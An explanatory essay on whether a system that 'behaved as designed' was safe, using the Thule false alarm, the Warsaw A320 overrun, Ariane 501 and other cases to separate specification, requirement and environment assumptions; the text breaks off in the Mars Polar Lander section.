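# Does "It Behaved as Designed" Show That a System Was Safe?

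## What does "it behaved as designed" mean?

Builders of automated systems often say "It behaved as designed" after an accident. A builder here is the company or body that designed, made or trained the system. The statement usually suggests that the cause was something else, such as an operator, the weather or another driver. Investigators, courts and regulators then have to work out what it proves. They need some care, because the words have several meanings and a system can do exactly what its builder specified and still hurt people.

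A Cold War false alarm shows the difficulty. On 5 October 1960 the American radar station at Thule, in Greenland, part of the new Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Its radars had picked up the rising moon. According to *Reaching for the Moon*, Time's profile of the project's manager Brainerd Holmes, the pulses travelled some 240,000 miles to the moon, returned after 2.6 seconds and looked on the screens just like echoes from much nearer missiles. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) reports that the warning reached NORAD, the North American air defence command, with a stated certainty of 99.9 percent.

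Nobody launched anything. In *The Limits of Correctness*, the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) describes an informal conference that met immediately and found an attack unlikely because the system was new, international tension was fairly low, and the Soviet leader Khrushchev was in New York. Accounts differ on other details. Wright notes that some describe officers calmly checking the equipment and others describe a sense of panic. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* gives the number of phantom missiles as "dozens".

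### The basic terms

Nothing at Thule had to break for this to happen. Engineers need a few distinctions to describe what did go wrong. Several go back to a 1997 paper by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, and the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* page sets out their definitions for students.

A *requirement* is a condition in the world that the system is meant to bring about or prevent. At Thule, the requirement was roughly that commanders should get a warning when missiles were coming and at no other time. But a radar can detect missiles only through echoes, so the engineers also needed a *specification*, a statement of how the system must respond to its inputs. For example, an echo with a certain strength, direction and movement must produce a warning. An *environment assumption* is a claim about the world that must be true for a system that meets its specification to also meet the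 requirement. The Thule designers relied on the assumption that only a missile would send back echoes that set off the alarm.

*Conformance* is agreement between a system's behaviour and its specification, and a *malfunction* is behaviour that departs from the specification. A *specification error* is a fault in the specification itself that leads a conforming system to do harm. Engineers use *verification* to check a system against its specification, and *validation* to check whether the specification suits the purpose. Years of verification at Thule could have missed the problem with the moon unless someone had first included the moon in the specification. Smith makes much the same point about a mathematical proof that the program was correct.

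A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some surroundings. The false warning was a hazard. Whether it led to harm depended on how tense that week was, and Wright points out that officers in the middle of a crisis could have read the same ambiguous data quite differently. *Safety* is the absence of unreasonable risk of harm in the conditions in which people use the system, so it depends on the surroundings as well as the machine.

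Hazards and failures only partly overlap. The textbook chapter *What is System Safety?* gives the example of a car going too fast for the road conditions, which is a hazard even though every component works. A fuel injection fault that reduces engine power is a failure, but generally not dangerous. Showing that nothing failed therefore rules out only some of the ways a system can do harm.

It is unclear whether the Thule system conformed to its specification. Time reported that the radars performed "up to every specification" and worked too well on the night of the moonrise, but this was praise for the radars as equipment, in a flattering portrait of the man who ran the project. McManus (1996), in *BMEWS*, a memoir by a technician who worked at the station, gives a different picture. By his account, the angles, speeds and Doppler readings (which indicate how fast a target is moving) of the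 moon echoes did not fit the computers' model of a real threat, but there were so many echoes that they swamped the computers, which sent out thousands of warnings. If so, echoes that failed the system's own test for a missile still produced missile warnings, which sounds like a malfunction unless the specification left open how to handle a flood of echoes. McManus was writing 36 years later and is not reliable on every point. He describes staff locking the doors of the Cheyenne Mountain bunker, but digging there did not begin until 1961. Smith holds that the program did not fail in terms of its model, and that the model was too simple for the world. He also writes as if no formal specification existed. If none did, there may be no exact answer to whether the system conformed, even though it looks like a textbook example of a system that did.

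As a repair, RCA engineers fitted the receivers with a "Moon Gater", which changed their frequency every second and a half, so that they were on a different frequency by the time the moon's echo arrived. The station did its job better after the change, but the receivers were left slightly out of tune. McManus recalls that lights in the monitoring rooms, which showed green for a healthy component and yellow for a marginal one, now routinely turned yellow.

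### Four things a builder may mean

A builder who says that a system behaved as designed may mean that no part broke, that the code matched the written specification, that the system did what its designers intended, or that it stayed within the limits disclosed to its users. People easily switch between these meanings because all four are true when things go well.

Suppose a shop has a sliding door at its entrance. Under its specification, the door opens when a sensor detects movement within two metres and closes after three seconds without movement. The designers intended the door to close when the doorway is empty. According to the shopkeeper's manual, the door closes only when the way is clear, it may stay open for up to ten seconds, and its drive belt can snap with age.

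| What happens | No part broke | Code matches specification | Behaviour matches designers' idea | Within disclosed limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A programmer types 0.3 seconds instead of 3, and the door shuts on a woman who pauses for a moment | Yes | No | No | No |
| A man stands still on the threshold for four seconds, and the door shuts on him | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The designers specify a fast opening speed, knowing that the panel could strike someone beside it, and leave this out of the manual; it strikes a child | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
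| The designers ask for eight seconds, to help wheelchair users, and the programmer obliges, but nobody updates the specification; a toddler runs out through the open door into the road | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The belt snaps, the door stays shut, and a customer walks into the glass | No | Yes | No | Yes |

In every row, somebody gets hurt, and the builder could truthfully say that the door behaved as designed in at least one of the four senses.

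The senses also require different evidence. A technician with a meter can usually establish whether a part broke. To check whether code matched its specification, an investigator needs both, and the specification must be definite enough to settle the question. It is harder to establish what the designers intended. Meeting notes and early drafts help, but people who describe their intentions after an accident have a stake in the answer. An investigator can check whether the behavior was disclosed by reading the manual, though a warning there does not change the door's weight.

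### Whose intention counts

Another problem with the third sense is that "the designers" rarely all agree, or even work in the same place. Smith gives an example in which the public wants peace. The President takes this to mean a strong defence, and the Defense Department takes a strong defence to mean nuclear weapons. The weapons designers ask for control systems to monitor radar signals. The computer companies get an order for a system that responds to six particular radar patterns, and the engineers are told to build amplifiers with certain characteristics. Finally, a technician writes a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four volts on a single wire.

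Smith asks, "If being correct means doing what was intended, whose intent matters?" He does not settle the matter. It might be the technician's intent, or what people with twenty years' hindsight would say somebody should have intended.

Each person in the chain turns a wish from above into an instruction for the person below, and part of the wish can be lost at each step. The technician's program may handle its two voltages perfectly even if the public doesn't get the peace it wished for. Conformance is also much easier to check at the bottom of the chain, where there are voltages to measure, than at the top. Smith sees designers being pushed toward the bottom when they have to allow for human operators, whose behaviour they cannot specify. They then specify what the machine does internally (raise this line by three volts) instead of what everyone cares about (launch only if the attack is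 real).

His comparison with a hospital shows how this affects blame. If the beams collapse, the supplier of the lumber or steel is at fault. If the beams hold but the operating-room door is too narrow for a bed, people blame the architects. If the building is fine but stands in the middle of a forest where no patient can reach it, they blame the planners. The steel company can correctly say that its beams behaved as designed, even though the hospital is useless. The claim therefore needs to specify which part of the system behaved as designed, and whose instructions it was measured against. With a trained AI system, even finding the lower end of the chain is hard, because nobody writes out the rules that turn its inputs into outputs.

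Smith's question matters for conformance, because somebody has to say what the system should conform to. It matters less for safety as defined above, because a door poses the same risk to a man standing on its threshold no matter which of its designers is asked.

### Can software malfunction at all?

Alan Turing (1950) drew a related distinction in his paper on whether machines can think. He thought the objection that machines cannot make mistakes confused two kinds of error. In an *error of functioning*, a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine behave differently from how its designers intended. Philosophers tend to ignore such faults and discuss "abstract machines", mathematical fictions that by definition never have them and so, in this sense, never make mistakes. An *error of conclusion* can arise only when people attach a meaning to the machine's output. A machine that types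 out a false equation has made an error of this kind, even if every circuit is working. Turing added that a machine that draws general conclusions from experience, by some method of scientific induction, must be expected to get some of them wrong.

The moonrise alarm is usually described as an error of conclusion, because the signals were taken to mean missiles and there were none. NORAD's false alerts of June 1980 look like errors of functioning. Routine messages that should have reported "000" missiles went out with some of the zeros changed to twos, and the Pentagon blamed a failed 46-cent chip. That diagnosis was shaky, since the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes Defense Secretary Harold Brown telling President Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again in tests. An alert in November 1979 is harder to classify. Software that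 simulated a Soviet attack for tests ended up on the live warning display, and NORAD's commander later conceded that the precise failure could not be replicated.

Turing's scheme leaves out the kind of case where most modern trouble occurs. The programmer who typed 0.3 instead of 3 caused no mechanical or electrical fault, but the door still departs from its specification. *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) argues that, strictly speaking, this is not a malfunction of the software.

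They begin with ordinary artefacts, which can go wrong in two ways. An artefact *dysfunctions* when it does its job less reliably or less well than one can justifiably expect of its kind, like a cracked windscreen wiper. It *misfunctions* when it does its job but has a harmful side effect that a comparable product avoids. One of their examples is a gas oven that cooked well but scorched the kitchen floor. The manufacturer had not installed a heat shield in any oven of that model, so the design was to blame. Exhaust fumes from a petrol car do not count as a misfunction, in their view, as long as no comparable car can avoid them. They do not include "not burning the floor" in the oven's function, because the list of harms to exclude would never end. They think freedom from harm is better understood as a constraint on how a thing performs its function. The endless list of harms is also a problem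 for anyone who hopes to write a complete specification of safe behaviour.

They argue that software differs from ovens and wipers because a copy of a program does not wear out. Suppose a programmer means to multiply two numbers, x and y, but mistakenly writes code that adds them. Every copy adds equally well, so none dysfunctions, and one should judge each copy against x + y, the function that the code actually has. The same goes for side effects. A patch for *EVE Online* once used the name of a file that Windows needed to start, and several thousand computers would not start. The fault lay in the design that all the copies shared. A program as a whole may misfunction in a loose sense, compared with a rival that does the same work without the side effect, but even this reduces to an error in design or specification. Hardware faults aside, what people call a software malfunction is normally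 a design error, for which only the designer is responsible.

If that is right, "the software behaved as designed" is true of every program that has ever run on working hardware, including the worst one, so it cannot help to excuse a builder. The disagreement is partly about words. The adding program does malfunction, in the sense given earlier, when measured against a written specification that asks for multiplication, but Floridi and colleagues measure it against its own code. Their claim about responsibility is substantive, however, and it has drawn a reply.

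De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, find that the argument presupposes that a software engineer has complete control over what the machine does and that software is a self-contained unit. They reject both presuppositions. Modern software is too complex for any technique to locate every fault in it, and many people and processes besides the engineer are involved in building and running it. Its performance can therefore vary, often for the worse, without a hardware failure or a design error. On their website, Understanding Software (2025), they add that there is generally no single, clear answer to what failed, why, and who could have anticipated it.

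The point about complexity seems weaker. A mistake that nobody could have found may still be a mistake in the design, even if it would be harsh to blame the designer for it. The point about self-containedness is more serious. Floridi and colleagues do consider a correct program that a faulty compiler (the software that translates code into machine instructions) turns into a wrong one, and they attribute the fault to the compiler. That works when one component is plainly wrong, but much less well when the program, the compiler and the operating system each do what their makers specified and the trouble lies in the combination, which perhaps no one designed.

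Both sides are arguing about where a fault lies and who is responsible for it, and a builder's statement that a system "behaved as designed" can lead to the same argument after an accident. Anyone hearing that statement needs to distinguish whether the system did what its builder specified from whether the specification was safe.

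## Why can a system that meets its specification be unsafe?

A specification covers only what happens where a machine meets its surroundings, but people usually care about effects beyond that point. Passengers in a lift want to get to the fourth floor, while the computer that controls the lift can do little more than switch a motor on and off and read some sensors in the shaft. Getting them there also depends on the cables, brakes, doors and the passengers themselves, so the builder has to make assumptions about each.

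The software engineer Michael Jackson wrote this down as a formula. It appears in Jackson (1997), *The meaning of requirements*:

E, S ⊢ R

R is the requirement, E the environment assumptions and S the specification. The sign ⊢ means that R follows from E and S by logic alone. Jackson insists that the deduction must need no other knowledge of the world. If it depends on an unstated assumption that the cable does not slip, that assumption belongs in E, where readers can ask whether it is true.

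### How the lift gets to the floor

Jackson's lift controller has to bring the car up to a floor and stop it there. His E includes these facts:

- With the motor on and set to "up", the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds.
- The car can only move vertically, from one floor to the next.
- Each floor has a sensor, which is on while the car is anywhere from 8.25 inches below the floor to 0.25 inches above it.
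- If the motor goes off while the car is rising, the car coasts another 8 inches and halts.

S requires the machine to set the motor to "up", switch it on, wait until the sensor at the right floor comes on, and then switch the motor off. The sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor. The car then coasts 8 inches and stops 0.25 inches below the floor. If R requires the car to stop within 0.5 inches of the floor, E and S together entail R.

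The controller never measures the car's position. It has an on/off sensor and relies on E for everything else. Jackson calls the events and states that a machine has in common with its surroundings *shared phenomena*. The sensor coming on is one example. A specification can mention only these phenomena, but requirements are mostly about other things, such as the car's position or a passenger's safety.

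### Where the guarantee can break

Suppose that the controller did exactly what S says and a passenger still got hurt. If R came true, it must have left out the hazard that hurt the passenger. If R did not come true, then either E was false or R never followed from E and S. These are the only possible explanations, though one accident can combine several of them.

A worn brake is enough to make E false. If the car coasts 12 inches instead of 8, it stops 3.75 inches above the floor and the passenger trips on the way out, even though the controller switched off the motor at the right moment. The moonrise at Thule was a failure of this kind. An assumption can also become false later. Jackson points out that a new system may change traffic patterns or people's habits and skills in ways that are very hard to predict, and E has to describe the world as it will be with the system running.

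Sometimes people know that an assumption can fail and take responsibility for keeping it true. In January 1995, an X-31 research aircraft crashed in California after ice blocked the unheated probe that supplied air-pressure readings to its flight computer. *Wondering about Mishaps with Computer-Based Flight Control* (Ladkin, 1996) describes the online argument about the crash. One participant argued that the computer had no bug, because nobody had meant it to detect such a sensor failure and it did what it was designed to do. A NASA engineer confirmed that the project had explicitly decided against heating the probe and had not adapted the control system to cope with icing. The readings were therefore reliable only as long as people kept the aircraft out of icing conditions. Another participant suggested that nobody had properly told the pilot that the heating was disconnected.

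A requirement can also leave out a hazard. One of Jackson's sample requirements is that the doors of a lift standing at a floor should begin to open within half a second of a passenger pressing the open-doors button. It does not specify when the doors must stay shut, so a lift that opened them at every press of the button, even between floors, would satisfy it.

Finally, S may never have been sufficient. Suppose its author misreads the data sheet and writes that the motor should switch off when the sensor goes *off* again. By then the car is a quarter of an inch above the floor, so it stops 8.25 inches above it. Every assumption in E is true, R is sensible, and the machine meets S. The mistake is in the deduction, and a careful colleague could find it on paper.

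For some requirements, no specification would be enough. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. A conventional lift can't detect who pressed which button, so no program could do this unless the customer changed the equipment.

### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway at Warsaw and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died, one of the pilots and a passenger. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) found that the aircraft was serviceable and traced the late braking to conditions its designers had programmed into it.

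An A320 has several ways to slow down after landing. Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that destroy lift and so put the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Thrust reversers direct the engines' exhaust forward. The wheels also have brakes. The designers made each of these wait for signs that the aircraft had landed:

- The ground spoilers needed both main landing-gear struts (the shock absorbers in the legs) to compress, each under a load of at least 6,300 kg. Failing that, they needed the wheels on both legs to be turning at a speed equivalent to more than 72 knots (about 133 km/h).
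- The thrust reversers needed both struts to compress, with no alternative.
- The wheel brakes waited for the wheels to spin up. The report gives the threshold as 72 knots in one place and as 0.8 of a computed reference speed in another.

The pilots could not override the lock on the spoilers and reversers, even in an emergency.

The report does not explain why the designers wanted such a lock, but the danger is clear from what the devices do. Spoilers that came out fully during the approach would take away the lift holding the aircraft up. An engine that went into reverse in the air would push backwards, and if only one reversed, it would also swing the aircraft round. R therefore required both that the devices work on the runway when the pilots activated them and that the spoilers and reversers stay locked in flight.

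The computers could not directly detect whether the aircraft was on the runway, so "on the runway" is not a shared phenomenon. They had switches on the struts and sensors on the wheels, and the designers needed assumptions to connect these to the runway. To prevent reverse thrust in flight, they had to assume that if both struts are compressed, the aircraft is on the ground. To provide braking, they had to assume the converse, that if the aircraft is on the ground, both struts are compressed or become so almost at once. Making the first assumption more reliable can make the second less reliable. Requiring two compressed struts instead of one reduces the chance that a faulty switch will release the reversers in the air, but it increases the chance that the computers will fail to recognise an awkward landing.

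At Warsaw the landing was awkward. The flight recorders show this sequence, with distances measured from the start of the 2,800-metre runway:

| Seconds after first contact | Distance (m) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 | Right main gear touches |
| 3 | 1,028 | Nose gear touches |
| 4 | 1,113 | Pilots select full reverse thrust |
| 9 | 1,525 | Left main gear touches |
| 11 | 1,680 | Spoilers fully out |
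| about 13 | about 1,830 | Wheel brakes begin to act |
| 14 | 1,900 | Reversers at full power |
| 31 | 2,800 | Aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots |
| 34 | 2,890 | Aircraft hits the embankment |

The pilot tried the brakes right after the aircraft first touched the runway. When nothing happened, he asked the other pilot to help. The aircraft covered more than a kilometre after first touching down before the brakes began to work.

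### Why the struts did not compress

The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in the wind. *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* explains that pilots who expect windshear often approach faster in case the wind suddenly slows them. If the wind doesn't slow them, they arrive too fast, and the wings still carry much of the aircraft's weight over the runway. The A320 was flying at about 159 knots at a height of 50 feet, when the reference speed for its weight was 130 knots.

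*Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (Leyman, 1996) estimates that at 152 knots, roughly the speed of first contact, the wings were still lifting 51.5 tonnes and only 7.3 tonnes rested on the landing gear. That is enough to compress one strut, but compressing both takes at least 12.6 tonnes. The pilot had also banked right to counter a crosswind, so the right leg took the load. Leyman calculated that even with level wings, the braking sequence would have started about four seconds late.

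Wheel speed could also have triggered the spoilers, but the left wheels were off the ground, and the tyres that were touching slid on a film of water (*aquaplaning*) instead of spinning up.

The flight crew manual made this harder to foresee. Ladkin's *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams* quotes the manual as saying that the spoilers would extend automatically "At MLG touch down", where MLG is the main landing gear. A pilot would naturally take this to mean the moment when the wheels touched the runway, but the computers used the moment when the sensors registered a landing. Ladkin recommends listing every such quantity twice, once as it is in the world and once as the system senses it, because the two can differ. Doing so would have recorded the assumption that they matched, but someone would still have had to question it.

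### Did the braking logic cause the overrun?

Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw attributed the accident primarily to the crew's incorrect decisions and actions after they received the windshear information. It added that design features of the aircraft and gaps in its operations manual had affected what the crew did.

The crew made many errors. They switched off the weather radar once they could see the airport, although it could have shown them the storm front. The tower gave them out-of-date wind information, but they also did not act on the cockpit display, which showed a tailwind well over the permitted 10 knots. The tailwind was 18 knots at touchdown. They did not work out whether the runway was long enough for their speed, and they chose to land without automatic braking. After touching down fast and far along the runway, they tried to brake, although they could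 still have taken off again and gone around.

The commission also calculated that, at its speed when both main legs were down, the aircraft needed roughly 1,746 metres to stop. It had 1,275 metres left. At the right speed, the runway was ample even in bad conditions. The manual's figure for a complete landing with a 10-knot tailwind and 6 mm of water on the runway was 1,964 metres, without reverse thrust.

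This is evidence against blaming the logic alone, but it doesn't show that the logic played no part. The calculation begins 755 metres after first contact, so it takes the nine-second wait as given. Leyman tried to separate the causes by removing them one at a time. He estimated that the aircraft needed 3,160 metres from the start of the runway to stop completely. Without the delay in braking, and with everything else unchanged, it would have needed 2,745 metres and stopped with about 55 metres to spare. If instead it had crossed the threshold no more than 20 knots above the reference speed, the lower speed alone would have reduced the distance to 2,700 metres.

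These effects are linked, because a slower aircraft presses harder on its wheels and so also gets its brakes sooner. Leyman estimated that a landing at the limits in Lufthansa's manual, with wings level, would have avoided the delay and taken 2,225 metres. He concluded that it was not useful to single out one cause. That seems right about the causes, but it leaves open whether the specification was good enough.

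Leyman had a stake in that question. He had been a chief engineer at British Aerospace and had worked on the A320's landing gear, though he stressed that his analysis was independent. Ladkin reports that Leyman and the software-safety specialist Peter Mellor disagreed. Mellor regarded a system's undesirable behaviour as a design fault. He noted that Airbus could have corrected the braking in software, or in hardware by making the strut switches close under a lighter load. Leyman objected that users must treat a system reasonably, and that no one can design an aircraft to tolerate every departure from its limits.

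Leyman's objection works for the tailwind, which was nearly twice the limit at touchdown, but less well for the other conditions of the landing. He acknowledges that landing on one wheel in a crosswind apparently followed company practice. Lufthansa's manual also let pilots add up to 20 knots for windshear. Leyman calculated that the logic could cope with 23 knots above the normal approach speed, which left a margin of 3 knots in gusty weather, and he thought that insufficient. Airbus's manual allowed only 15 extra knots, which left a more reasonable 8. Airbus and Lufthansa were therefore using different versions of E, and the specification was considerably safer under Airbus's. If safety depends on the conditions in which people actually use a system, this one should be judged by Lufthansa's version, because the airline's pilots were flying by it.

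There were also two ways to repair the system. One was to change S. On the larger A330 and A340, according to Leyman, one main leg and the nose leg are enough to trigger braking. The other was to make E true more often. Leyman had heard informally that Lufthansa recommended less flap in extreme weather, and that Airbus later added logic to shed some lift immediately on touchdown. The commission wanted Airbus to consider a third option, an emergency override for the pilots, which would bring back some of the risk of reverse thrust in flight, through human error.

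### What a proof of correctness proves

Even the most thorough check that the A320's computers obeyed S would not have shortened the landing. The strictest check of this kind is *program verification*, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. By the mid-1980s the US Defense Department had spent many millions of dollars on it. Smith asked whether people could sleep more easily if military systems had such proofs, and he answered no.

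His example is a program that splits a number into factors. The specification requires it to take a number C and produce numbers A and B such that A × B = C. Somebody writes the program, proves that it meets the specification, and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14. The program always returns 1 and the original number, and the proof is sound because 1 × C = C.

The programmer forgot to say that A and B should differ from 1 and from C. If the next version of the specification rules out 1, the program may return −1 and −14, whose product is also 14. If the specification instead demands whole numbers greater than 1, no correct answer exists for 13. In Jackson's terms, the customer's R was a useful pair of factors, and S never entailed it. Even in plain arithmetic, with no weather or pilot involved, one unstated wish was enough to make what the programmer proved differ from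 what the user wanted.

Smith concludes that a proof of correctness shows only that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, are compatible. He wants computer scientists to call this *relative consistency* and drop the word "correctness". If the proof fails, he adds, there is no more reason to trust the specification than the program. In practice people usually have to adjust both until they fit.

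Smith doubts that writing specifications more carefully would solve the problem. A customer ordering a refrigerator might write a contract so precise that any refrigerator meeting it should be acceptable. The contract would specify the temperature, volume, power consumption and price, but probably not that the refrigerator must not fling projectiles across the kitchen when someone opens the door. The contract can also be too strict. A customer who puts a running toaster inside could complain that the refrigerator fails to stay at the specified temperature, so the contract needs to define proper use. People who read contracts fill such gaps with common sense, which Smith thought the computers of his day lacked.

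### Replies to Smith

Smith concedes that trying to write a proof is useful, though more for the attempt than for the finished proof. People who try have to set out in full the model of the world on which both the program and the specification rest, and they often discover mistakes while doing so.

How much attempting a proof helps depends on what the designers try to prove. A proof that the A320's program met its specification would have referred to strut switches and wheel speeds, but not to the runway. To prove Jackson's larger claim, that the pilots will have braking whenever the aircraft is on the runway, somebody would have had to state that an aircraft on the runway compresses both its struts. An engineer who knew about crosswind landings might well have objected. Smith's doubt that a proof would have helped at Thule is justified for a proof about the program. If the designers had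 tried to prove that an alarm always meant missiles, they would have had to state that nothing else could return such echoes. Somebody could then have challenged that assumption, although they might all still have believed it.

Ladkin (1996) gives the most detailed reply in *Limiting Program Verification*. He disputes Smith's premise that every program rests on a simplified model that only approximates the world. He accepts that some do, including Smith's example of a system that gives drugs to patients based on a rough model of how their bodies respond. But leaving things out doesn't always make a description less exact. If a jacket is red, saying so is true whether or not one mentions the pockets. And a program that calculates the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers needs no model of anything outside mathematics. One can state exactly what it should do and prove that it does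 so, provided the hardware works.

Ladkin also borrows an argument from George Berkeley's criticism of John Locke's theory of perception. If engineers could know only their model of a patient, they could not tell whether it resembled the patient. Since they can tell, at least sometimes, they must have some access to the world apart from the model. They may therefore be able to describe the world directly in the specification.

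This refutes the claim that verification can never show that a system does what people intend, but it helps less with aircraft. Ladkin's clearest successes are programs whose requirements are about numbers, so E is almost empty, and he agrees with Smith that requirements are the weak point everywhere else. Even people who can look directly at a runway can make false assumptions about it.

Ladkin also accounts for broken hardware and fallible people. One proves that either the hardware has failed or the system does P. For a system with a human operator, one proves that if the operator does their part, the system does its own. Both statements can be rigorous, but they remain true even when there is an accident. If someone had proved that an A320 stops on the runway when its pilots keep within the permitted speed and tailwind, the Warsaw overrun would not have contradicted the proof. Ladkin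 concedes that the "if" part can be hard to guarantee, and says that this is not a matter of logical rigour. He is right, but the passengers' safety depends on the "if" part holding.

The philosopher James Fetzer also took up Smith's argument and found more layers of models, which he thought programmers could not avoid. A specification is a model of a problem, and a program is a model of a possible solution. The programming language adds another layer, because a high-level language is a model of an abstract machine and a low-level language is a model of a physical one. A proof about the abstract machine therefore supports conclusions about what will happen on a runway only if we also assume that the physical machine behaves like the abstract one.

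Smith and Ladkin disagree about whether there is always a gap between specification and intention, but both expect one in any system that has to deal with weather, bodies or traffic.

### Departures that do no harm

Jackson's formula also allows the opposite case, in which a system violates its specification but still meets its requirement. S is sufficient for R when E holds, but R can be true without S. Suppose the relay in the lift is slow, and the motor runs for another quarter of an inch after the sensor comes on. The controller has violated its specification, which required it to switch the motor off at once. But the car now coasts from 8 inches below the floor and stops exactly level with it, which is better than the designers planned.

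Engineers often design systems so that departures from the specification are harmless. Ladkin notes that a fault-tolerant system can keep working as intended after some of its parts fail. An investigator who finds a malfunction after an accident therefore still has to show that it contributed to the accident.

A malfunction might even have saved the A320. If the switch on its left strut had been stuck closed, the computers would have registered a landing as soon as the right strut compressed, and the spoilers and reversers could have worked from about 770 metres along the runway. On Leyman's figures, the aircraft might have stopped just short of the runway's end. But on every other flight, the same stuck switch would have left the right strut as the only safeguard against reverse thrust in the air.

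## What follows from the claim after an accident?

Investigators often hear that a system behaved as designed before they know much else about the accident. Taken strictly, the claim means that the system met its specification. If it is true, no malfunction caused the injuries, and an error in the specification is one of the remaining explanations. The claim should therefore make an investigator more suspicious of the specification, although builders usually offer it as reassurance.

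### Ruling out malfunction

In an invented example, an investigator first estimates a 30% chance that a malfunction caused the accident, a 40% chance that an operator or outsider did, and a 30% chance that a specification error did. She then studies the logs and concludes that the system met its specification. This rules out malfunction, so she divides each of the other two probabilities by their 70% total, which gives 57% for the operator or outsider and 43% for a specification error.

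Both rise by the same factor, so the odds between them stay at 4 to 3. A builder who uses the claim to blame the operator therefore needs separate evidence about the operator. If a video showed that the operator and everyone else had acted properly, only the specification error would remain.

The size of the change depends on what exactly the investigator accepts. Suppose her 30% for malfunction consisted of 10% for a broken part and 20% for code that departed from the specification:

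| What she accepts | Broken part | Faulty code | Operator or outsider | Specification error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| No part broke | 0% | 22% | 44% | 33% |
| The system probably met its specification (80% sure) | 7% | 13% | 46% | 34% |
| The system certainly met its specification | 0% | 0% | 57% | 43% |

A builder who has shown only that no part broke has hardly changed the picture.

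The example simplifies by giving each accident a single cause, but at Warsaw the crew's decisions and the braking logic both contributed to the overrun. Suppose that a specification error also contributed to half of the accidents that the investigator attributed to operators or outsiders. Excluding the 30 malfunctions in every 100 accidents leaves 70, and a specification error would have contributed to 50 of those, or 71%.

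The result also depends on the first estimates, which the builder's claim cannot supply. They have to come from experience with similar accidents.

### Why the same response happens again

If the claim is true, it also means that every vehicle with the same specification will do what this one did when it meets the same conditions. A burst brake hose is different, because a mechanic can replace it and the other vehicles still have sound hoses.

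Suppose each of a fleet's 1,000 vehicles makes ten trips a day, and one trip in 10,000 contains the conditions that trigger the response. The fleet makes 10,000 trips a day, so the response occurs about once a day. A builder testing one vehicle at the same rate would wait an average of 1,000 days, or nearly three years, to see it once. The builder could therefore have tested honestly for months without encountering those conditions.

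The response may still rarely cause harm. If one occurrence in 100 injures someone, the fleet injures three or four people a year. Part failures can also repeat across vehicles, as when a factory fits a bad batch of hoses to hundreds of them. Repetition also has some advantages, because investigators can reproduce a specified response on purpose and a single software update can correct the whole fleet.

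Installing a backup is a common safeguard, but it doesn't help when the same conditions make both units fail. If two units each fail at random once in 1,000 flights, both will fail on the same flight only about once in a million flights. But if both run the same software and receive the same input, a software fault that stops one will also stop the other.

### Ariane 501

This happened on 4 June 1996, on the first flight of the European launcher Ariane 5. About 40 seconds after the flight sequence began, the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the report of the inquiry board chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, traces the loss to two working computers that switched themselves off.

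The computers belonged to the inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's orientation and movement. Ariane 5 carried two of these systems, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. Each tried to convert a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit format, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. The number was too large and caused an *exception*, a signal that the program cannot continue normally. The specification required a unit that detected any exception to report the failure, store the details and shut down its processor. The backup did this first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later.

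The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces broke up the rocket.

The calculation helped align the system before launch and served no purpose in flight. Engineers had let it run for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that earlier Ariane rockets could resume an interrupted countdown without a realignment that took 45 minutes or more. This had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need the feature, but the project kept it for commonality with Ariane 4. The number had always stayed small enough on Ariane 4's trajectory, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

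Engineers had foreseen this kind of overflow. They identified seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%, and because they believed those variables were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements and specification.

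Lions writes that the supplier "was only following the specification given to it". The specification was explicit about what to do after an exception, but it left out the flight conditions that would produce one. Shutting down made sense for a random hardware fault, because a fault in one unit gives no reason to expect the same fault in the other. The board thought the Ariane programme had considered only such faults. It recommended that sensors never stop sending their best estimates, and that engineers assume software is faulty until they have shown it is correct.

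The evidence in this case is unusually good because investigators found both units among the debris, read out their memories and reproduced the failure in a simulation. A test with simulated flight data before the launch would also have exposed the fault. The project had planned to include the real units in its simulations of the whole flight but dropped the idea in 1992, partly because it considered them already fully qualified. The board attributed the loss of guidance to "specification and design errors" in the units' software, and ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report* repeats that conclusion.

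### Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost contact with its Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999, just before it entered the Martian atmosphere. The lander could not send data during its descent because the project had decided to save money by leaving out the necessary equipment. Investigators therefore had to infer what happened. A review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, published its findings in *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000). The board could not exclude other failures, but it had little doubt that the probable cause was the software shutting down the descent engines too early.

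Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and counted two positive readings in a row as a touchdown. The likely sequence was as follows:

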